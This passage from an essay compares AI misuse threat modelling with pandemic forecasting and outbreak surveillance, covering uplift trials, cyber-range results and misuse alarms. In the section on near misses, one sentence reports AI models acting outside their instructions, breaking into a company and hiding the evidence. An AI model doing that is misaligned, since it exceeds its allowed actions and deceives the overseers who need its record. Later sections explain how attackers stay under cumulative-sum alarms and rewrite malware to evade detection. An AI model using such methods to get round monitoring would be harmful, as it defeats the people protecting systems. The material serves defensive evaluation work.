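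Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen replied in *Nature* that such a catalogue would not predict pandemics. Scientists knew of about 250 viruses that infect people, and only a few had caused major epidemics. Whether a virus spreads depends on details of the virus, its host and human behaviour that nobody can read from a genetic sequence. The three researchers recommended watching for infections among people who live and work close to animals, and sequencing viruses quickly once an outbreak starts.

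Suppose 700,000 animal viruses could infect people and ten of them will cause an epidemic in the next 50 years. A test that identifies all ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest would be far better than any existing test. It would still wrongly flag about 7,000 viruses, so its positive predictive value would be 10/7,010, or 0.14%.

Defenders of the project answered that a catalogue would be useful even if it did not name the next pandemic virus. It would show where risky groups of viruses live and help researchers develop drugs and vaccines that work against whole groups. COVID-19 supported both sides, because researchers had forecast the threat from its family of viruses but not the virus itself. PREDICT, an American pilot programme that ran for about ten years and cost around $200 million, did not identify the virus before it spread. But researchers, some of them partly funded by PREDICT,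 had collected related coronaviruses from bats and warned that some could infect human cells, and in 2017 a team showed that the drug remdesivir worked against several of them in the laboratory.

Zhang notes that MIT's AI Risk Repository collects more than 1,700 risks from published work. As with catalogues of viruses, a longer list does not show which entries will cause harm. Just as virologists could forecast trouble from coronaviruses, evaluators can probably forecast that models will help people who lack programming skills, but they are much less likely to predict which crimes those people will commit.

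### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected up to 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Thirteen went to hospital and one died. The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million for it.

The campaign began in October and vaccinated more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population, in ten weeks. The virus never spread beyond the base. In December the government stopped the campaign because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis from which most patients recover. The vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case per 100,000 recipients, or several hundred in total, and at least 25 people died. A 2003 Institute of Medicine review concluded that the evidence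 favoured a causal link.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg investigated the decision for the government in 1978. They found that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%, but nobody had shown the president these numbers. As officials passed the warning upwards, they began to present a possibility as a prediction. The health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

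The absence of a pandemic in 1976 is only weak evidence that the original estimates were wrong. An expert who put the chance of a pandemic at 2% gave a 98% chance of there being none, and one who put it at 20% still gave an 80% chance. The outcome therefore favours the first estimate over the second by a ratio of only 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. Mathews's version, which treated a pandemic as close to certain, did turn out to be wrong.

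Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for treating several decisions as one. Officials could have made the vaccine in the spring and waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone, as at least one adviser suggested. They also never said what evidence would make them stop. In 2006, David Sencer, who had led the CDC at the time, and his former colleague Donald Millar defended the campaign, arguing that when lives are at stake, overreacting is better than doing too little. Their argument is stronger for making the vaccine than for injecting it, because nearly all the harm came from the injections.

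The same distinction is useful in AI. Testing for a danger that never arrives does little harm, like keeping a stock of vaccine that goes unused. Evaluators can therefore test for a danger with a forecast probability of only 2%, and require a higher probability before they recommend restrictions.

### Testing a threat model before anyone is hurt

A threat model usually contains several smaller forecasts, which evaluators can check separately even when the predicted disaster is too rare to wait for. For example, an analyst who predicts that an amateur will use AI to make a biological weapon has to believe that some amateurs want to make one, that they cannot do the work with a search engine, that AI would give them what they lack, and that no later obstacle would stop them.

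Small errors in these beliefs multiply. If an analyst overestimates each of the four probabilities by a factor of two, the estimate for the whole chain is 16 times too high. The threat model must also specify how skilled the attacker is. Otherwise, the analyst can explain away almost any result by saying that the real attacker would be more skilled or less skilled.

An uplift trial checks the second and third beliefs together. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio for the result:

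*U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it*

A *U* of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a *U* of 5 means that people with AI did five times as well. If nobody in the control group succeeds, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that AI has made something newly possible. In a trial with ten people in each group, though, a single lucky success in the AI group would then be enough to make *U* infinite. They also recommend testing the AI alone, to see whether the people add anything.

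They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also warn against reading "no significant difference" as "no difference", because a small trial can easily miss a real effect. Even a large trial has to use safe substitute tasks, which may not predict performance on the dangerous ones.

### Novices in the laboratory and on screen

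Two studies published in February 2026 had different results for novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off.

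In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest.

| | Laboratory trial | On-screen study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Assigned at random | All | 47 |
| Measure | Share who completed all three core tasks | Share of answers that were correct |
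| Without AI | 6.6% (5 of 76) | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% (4 of 77) | Just over 17% |
| *U* | 0.79 | Roughly 3.4 |

Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the two accuracy percentages. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted. The models often did better alone than with a novice. Almost 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

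The laboratory result offers only limited reassurance, because so few people finished that the 95% interval for *U* runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes a fivefold uplift but not a doubling. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them the AI group had the higher completion rate. When they pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, though this interval also does not rule out zero effect.

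*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that faulty plans contributed to the result. For one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as asking for materials, but only 29 of them ended up with a plan that could have worked, partly because the models had given wrong advice. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. This finding weakens the view, held by some people, that the result proves laboratory work depends on practical skill that no chatbot can teach. The 2026 models no longer made the mistakes in question, so a new trial might well find more uplift.

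One of the people who ran the trial, writing for METR (2026), says it directly tested only one threat model and may understate what AI can do. For instance, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Four new leading models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took more than a year for a team of four. He proposes a trial every six months or so, with cheaper tests for each model in between.

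Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passes a preset threshold. But high benchmark scores had led people to expect more uplift than the laboratory trial found, so the prediction would need results from many such trials before anyone could trust it.

### Scoring the forecasters

The laboratory trial also tested the people who make threat models. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the forecasters' median predictions.

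| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, although they knew the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn, which would be a kind of mirroring. The result could also be partly chance, since there were only 17 virologists and one trial. Their largest proportional error was about AI, but they also greatly overestimated what novices could do without it. The second error matters for a threat model because an attacker who can already do the work gains less from AI.

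Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 who answered both before and after seeing the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters raised their median to 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They evidently believed that novices' laboratory skill was only one factor in the risk.

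Forecasts like these are useful because people wrote them down before they knew the results. An evaluator could ask everyone who has written a threat model to forecast the results of the next uplift trial, and give more weight to those whose forecasts come closest.

### Forecasts that prevent their own fulfilment

If developers act on a warning, the harm may never happen, and the warning will look wrong. This makes threat models hard to score. It also gives bad forecasters an excuse, since they can always say that the safeguards worked.

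Historical records sometimes show whether a precaution prevented a predicted harm. The 1976 vaccination campaign cannot have stopped swine flu, because the virus had disappeared months before the first injection, and four fifths of Americans were never vaccinated.

The 2024 elections are a less clear case. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the US vote. This shows demand, but most of the requests were probably jokes. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, provides better evidence because from August 2024 it would draw the candidates with few restrictions. Voters saw many such pictures, but researchers found no sign that they changed the result. Refusals by other companies are therefore unlikely to be the main reason that the feared widespread deception did not happen.

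The influence operations Anthropic reported are harder to judge because the company says it stopped several of them, including the French agency's network of news sites, before they could build an audience. Without that intervention, the sites might have found readers within a month or gone unread for years.

A provider could run an experiment to test forecasts of common, less severe misuse. Suppose a threat modeller forecasts that 200 fraudsters a month will use a service successfully, and the provider applies a filter to a random half of its accounts. Victims' complaints then lead investigators to 10 fraudsters in the filtered half and 95 in the other. Without the filter there would have been about 190, so the forecast was good. If the numbers were instead 10 and 12, the forecast was far too high and the filter had little effect. The investigators have to rely on complaints or another outside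 source because the filter changes what the provider can see.

No provider could justify such an experiment with biological weapons. It would have to keep other records:

| Record | If the forecast was wrong | If safeguards prevented the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests | Few, and mostly innocent | Some from people who rephrase and keep trying |
| What people do after a block | They give up or explain themselves | They open new accounts or switch to another model |
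| Trials with safeguards off | Participants gain little | Participants gain a lot |
| Models without safeguards | Little sign of the misuse | The misuse appears there |

None of these is decisive alone. The scientists in the five biological cases kept trying after Anthropic blocked them, and none is known to have wanted a weapon. A trial with safeguards off shows what people could do, but not whether anyone wants to do it. Misuse of downloaded models may leave no evidence until someone is hurt.

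The records are much more informative if the threat modellers say in advance what they expect to find. Before a safeguard takes effect, they could write down how many persistent attempts they expect in the first year and how much uplift a trial without the safeguard would show. If the expected attempts don't occur and the trial finds no uplift, they can't claim that the safeguard prevented the harm, and evaluators have a good reason to move some of the testing to other capabilities.

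## Whether early warning would come in time

If severe misuse always gave a sign beforehand, evaluators would have much less need for threat models. They could test for harms already under way, watch for weak signs of something worse, and write new tests when those signs appeared. Supporters of reactive prioritization can point out that serious attacks take preparation, in which people ask questions, make mistakes, recruit others and try things on a small scale. Supporters of anticipatory prioritization answer that these signs may be too faint to notice or come too late for anyone to act.

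Waiting for signs of misuse before building a test works only if the time between the first sign and the harm is longer than the response takes. Suppose investigators need two months to notice a sign and one to look into it, evaluators need three to build a test, and developers need two more to add safeguards. The response takes eight months, so if the sign appears six months before the harm, the safeguards come two months too late. If the evaluators had built the test in advance, the response would take five months and the safeguards would be ready a month before the harm.

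### How an outbreak alarm works

Public health agencies have tried for decades to get earlier warning through syndromic surveillance. The idea came from a 1993 outbreak in Milwaukee, where a parasite in the water supply made more than 400,000 people ill. *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that sales of diarrhoea medicine had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew of the outbreak, but nobody was monitoring them. People who fall ill tend to stay home from work, buy medicine at a pharmacy and then see a doctor about vague symptoms, all before a laboratory identifies the disease. A health department that tracks absences, sales and emergency visits might therefore gain several days.

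Interest in early warning grew quickly after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Early warning matters more for a biological attack than for a bomb, because a biological attack may go unnoticed until people fall ill. The CDC spent more than $75 million on a national system called BioSense, and within a few years nearly every US state and large city had a system or was planning one.

Many of these systems use a cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses over time:

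*S = max(0, previous S + count − mean − k)*

The mean is the number of cases in a normal week, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, so *S* grows only when the count exceeds the mean by more than *k*. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold, *h*. Because *S* cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period does not offset a later rise.

Suppose a provider normally blocks 10 requests a week for help with some weapon, and sets *k* at 2 and *h* at 8.

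| Week | Blocked requests | Count − mean − *k* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 9 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds in week four, even though requests fell from the week before. A rule that required a single week above 20 requests would have missed the rise.

Small increases take longer to detect. If requests jumped to 15 a week and stayed there, *S* would grow by 3 a week and the alarm would sound in the third week. At 13 a week it would sound in the ninth, and at 12 it would sound only if random variation pushed the count up. The provider can lower *k* or *h* to get an earlier alarm, but it will also get more false alarms. It also can't simply copy another provider's settings. *Early detection of influenza outbreaks*, a study of the system in Washington, DC, found that the best value of *k* depended on how many cases a hospital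 normally saw each day.

### How well the alarms performed

Stoto, a statistician then at RAND, tested four alarm methods by adding imaginary patients to a hospital's real records of flu-like illness. The 18 extra patients arrived over three days in one pattern and over nine days in the other.

| Simulated outbreak | Chance of an alarm outside flu season | Chance of an alarm in flu season |
|---|---|---|
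| Fast (three days) | About 50% by day 2, nearly 100% by day 3 | 3–19% by day 3 |
| Slow (nine days) | About 20% by day 6 and 50% by day 9, with the better methods | Under 10% by day 9 |

A health department monitoring for a biological attack has to set its alarm threshold high enough in winter that ordinary flu doesn't trigger it, and an attack can then go unnoticed among the flu cases. AI providers probably see similar surges of harmless activity. After the release of a new model or a film about a bioweapon, many curious people will ask alarming questions, and a provider that raises its threshold to cope will be less likely to notice someone dangerous.

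Alarms did better on real outbreaks. Four research teams searched 23 months of records from five metropolitan areas, without knowing when the outbreaks had happened. With thresholds that gave a false alarm every two to six weeks, each team's best method found all eight outbreaks of respiratory illness. Two teams typically found them on the first day, and the other two about three days later. The teams typically found six of the seven outbreaks of stomach illness within one to three days. These were natural outbreaks that analysts had been able to identify afterwards, so they were probably easier to detect than a small attack.

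An early alarm is useful only if it comes before someone notices the problem anyway. In *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006) compared how quickly a cumulative-sum alarm and ordinary doctors would detect a simulated attack. The doctors, who would discover it when a patient's blood test came back positive, took about four days on average.

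| | One false alarm every 10 days | One false alarm every 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that set off the alarm | 94–100% | 82–98% |
| Attacks detected before a doctor diagnosed a case | 51–59% | 19–28% |
| Average time gained | About 1 day | About 8 hours |

A day's earlier warning could save thousands of lives after such an attack. But some health departments wait a day for a second alarm before they act, which would use up the day gained. The alarm also doesn't show which patients to investigate. If a hospital expects 50 patients with flu symptoms and gets 55, investigators have to check all 55 to find the extra five.

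Other studies found similar trade-offs. *The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks*, a systematic review, describes a simulation in which BioSense detected 24% to 77% of outbreaks in 3.3 to 6.1 days, with false alarms on 1% to 2% of days. Detection ranged from 21% to 95% in *in silico Surveillance*, where a looser threshold improved detection only slightly but greatly increased false alarms.

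In 2004 the CDC published a framework for evaluating these systems by how quickly they detect outbreaks, how many they miss, how many of their alarms are false and whether they are useful in practice. Biological attacks are too rare to provide enough data for this, so the CDC endorsed the use of simulated outbreaks, as Buckeridge and colleagues note. AI providers could do the same by having testers pose as abusers and counting how many the monitors catch. This would probably overestimate the monitors' sensitivity, because the testers would behave the way threat modellers expect abusers to behave.

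### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches. Its estimates could come out a week or two before the CDC's, which relied on figures collected from doctors. Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came in spring, outside the usual season. In the winter of 2012–13 it estimated more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC recorded. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

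David Lazer and colleagues found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that Google's flu estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google had chosen its search terms from 50 million candidates by matching them to only 1,152 data points, so some terms matched by coincidence, perhaps because people search for them every winter. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest more health-related searches, which altered the data without any change in the number of sick people. CDC figures that were several weeks old gave better forecasts than Google's current ones.

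AI providers face both problems. They have enormous numbers of conversations but very few confirmed cases of severe misuse, so they can easily find patterns that fit the known cases by chance. They also change their models, classifiers and prices every few months, and any of these changes can alter the number of suspicious requests. A provider could reduce the second problem by running its old and new classifiers side by side for a few weeks after each update.

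### False alarms when the target is rare

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and 100 of them belong to dangerous people. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | About 10,000 | About 10,090 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts are dangerous. If each flagged account takes an hour to investigate, one person would need more than five years to check them all. For half of the flagged accounts to be dangerous, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless accounts. Health officials face the same problem. If each of the roughly 3,000 US counties had an alarm that went off falsely once every 1,000 days, there would be about three false alarms a day.

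A second check helps more if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If it were just as accurate and its errors were unrelated, 81 dangerous accounts and about 10 harmless ones would still be flagged. But if the first check wrongly flags a virologist, the second probably will too. If the second check wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless accounts that reached it, about 1,000 of these would remain and only 7.5% of the alarms would be true.

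Investigators can also look for more specific symptoms. Fever with a rash is rare and suggests smallpox, so an alarm for that combination should work better than one for flu symptoms, according to Issues in Science and Technology. However, it would miss any attack with other symptoms. Health officials can improve an alarm this way only if they have some idea of what to expect, so even an AI evaluator who prefers to wait for warning signs needs a threat model.

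### How much warning cyber tests have given

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence on lead time in AI, because both the tests and the misuse have dates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into over many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first success, in April 2026, on a range called The Last Ones. The range simulates a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete a range, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

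Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment. AISI therefore built harder ranges.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest test, Zero Energy. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. The models had to do original research, forming hypotheses about the defences, running experiments and building their own tools. One of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

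| Date of result | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

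*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, a price that would not deter many attackers. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and an error in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test does not show whether human defenders would have noticed the intrusion during those 15 hours.

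Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The jump from no successes to complete success probably overstates how suddenly the underlying skills improved. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps in a row and the model gets one try at each. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would finish about 1% of its attacks. At 97% per step it would finish 54%, and at 99.5%, 90%. A test that records only finished attacks would show almost no progress until the model was already close to succeeding.

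Tests of separate skills can give earlier warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Zero Energy, but its 27% on these scenarios already showed substantial ability.

### When the misuse appeared

In November 2026, Google's threat analysts published a report on AI misuse. Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, quotes the company's statement that attackers use AI to scan software updates continuously, work out which flaw each one fixes, and build an attack on it "all without human involvement". They can then attack organisations that have not yet installed the update. Google Threat Intelligence Group puts the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator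 still involved. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said the attackers were exploiting unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale, without using groundbreaking methods.

The table compares public test results with public reports of the most similar misuse.

| Capability | Shown in AISI's tests | Misuse reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out an attack on a network | April 2026, without human help | November 2025, with people directing it | Misuse came 5 months earlier |
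| Finding flaws and building attacks on them | April 2026 | November 2026, using flaws that updates had revealed | Tests came 7 months earlier |
| Breaking into a hardened network through original research | December 2026 | Not among the cases Anthropic described in September, or the methods Hultquist described in November | Unknown |

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 took place before any model had finished an AISI range. The ranges tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack unaided, but the spies could step in when necessary. An evaluator who waited for a model to finish a range would have been too late for this misuse. Partial scores were more useful, because a human attacker could supply some of the steps a model failed to complete. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on The Last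 Ones.

The seven-month figure is rough. Attackers must have started before Google published, and some models could already exploit flaws before April. The test results and the misuse also involved different tasks, since an attacker can learn where to look from a published update. Test results also don't always come before a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so AISI's public report came at least two months after customers could use the model with its safeguards on.

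The campaign also gives some support to using observed misuse to decide what to evaluate. Anthropic described the campaign about ten months before it reported, in September 2026, that every class of attacker it investigated was using the same method. An evaluator who took the first case seriously had time to build a test before the method became common, though not before the first attack.

Evaluators may have less time before downloadable models catch up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the same four-to-seven-month gap applied to Mythos Preview, downloadable models of similar skill would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict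 whether downloadable models will match the recent jumps. Still, the eight-month response in the earlier example would be too slow if the gap is four to seven months.

### Why nobody may have seen misuse

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The cyber cases in its report, from December 2025 to August 2026, all involved weaker models. One possible explanation is that the danger was exaggerated, but there are at least three others.

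Attackers may not have had access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so few criminals could try it. This can't fully explain the later models, because the report includes one case of someone using a Fable or Mythos model for illicit distillation (training another model on its answers). Restricted access also protects people only until a competitor releases a similar model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

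Attackers may have tried Mythos, been stopped by its safeguards and gone back to weaker models. Anthropic says the safeguards greatly reduce the model's ability to do harmful cyber tasks. If they did stop attackers, the capability is as dangerous as the tests suggest, and evaluators should focus on whether anyone can get past the safeguards.

Or Anthropic may have missed the misuse. Members of one criminal group stole the keys that companies use to pay for AI services, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear to the provider to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic also says that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. Investigators who look for unusually skilled users may therefore overlook the people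 responsible.

The period was also short, since Mythos Preview had existed for less than five months by the end of August. By the rule for empty records, finding no cases in that time is compatible with a true rate of about seven a year even if Anthropic detects every case, and more than 70 a year if it detects one in ten. Abraham and colleagues call the equivalent stage in their scheme "no evidenced occurrence" and warn against treating it as proof that a harm is absent.

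A count of misuse can also leave out a relevant warning. According to Mancini, in July 2026 OpenAI models acting outside their instructions broke into the start-up Hugging Face and hid the evidence. Nobody had told them to do this, so the break-in doesn't count as human misuse, but it showed that AI could break into a real company. An evaluator who tracked near misses of every kind would have had this evidence two months before Anthropic reported finding no malicious use of its strongest models.

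### Attackers who know about the alarm

Unlike biological viruses, attackers can learn how an alarm works and avoid setting it off. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware. If a product had, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until none detected it. Each new detection rule used to give defenders some time, because attackers had to make new tools by hand. Attackers may now be able to replace their tools faster than defenders can write new rules.

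Someone who knows how a cumulative sum works can stay below its threshold. In the earlier example, the alarm ignores any excess of up to two requests a week. A group that added two a week would make more than 100 extra requests in a year, and only random variation would set off the alarm. The group could also spread its requests over several providers so that none of them saw a rise. Providers could counter this by sharing their counts, although pooled figures can hide a rise at a single provider.

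Attackers can also increase their activity slowly enough that it looks normal. Many alarms recalculate the mean from recent weeks so that harmless growth in the service doesn't trigger them. Suppose blocked requests stay at 10 a week for a long time and then grow by one every week. If the mean stays fixed at 10, the alarm sounds in the sixth week, when there are 16 requests. If the mean is instead the average of the previous four weeks, the alarm sounds in the nineteenth week, when there are 29. If requests grow by 0.8 a week, the alarm that uses the four-week average never sounds, however many requests there eventually are.

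A provider can run both alarms, keep the settings secret and change them from time to time. Attackers cannot influence a capability test, because its result depends on the model and on how well the evaluators draw out its abilities. If evaluators run cheap tests of separate skills on every new model before release, they can get a warning even when every abuser is hiding, but only about skills they have already thought of.
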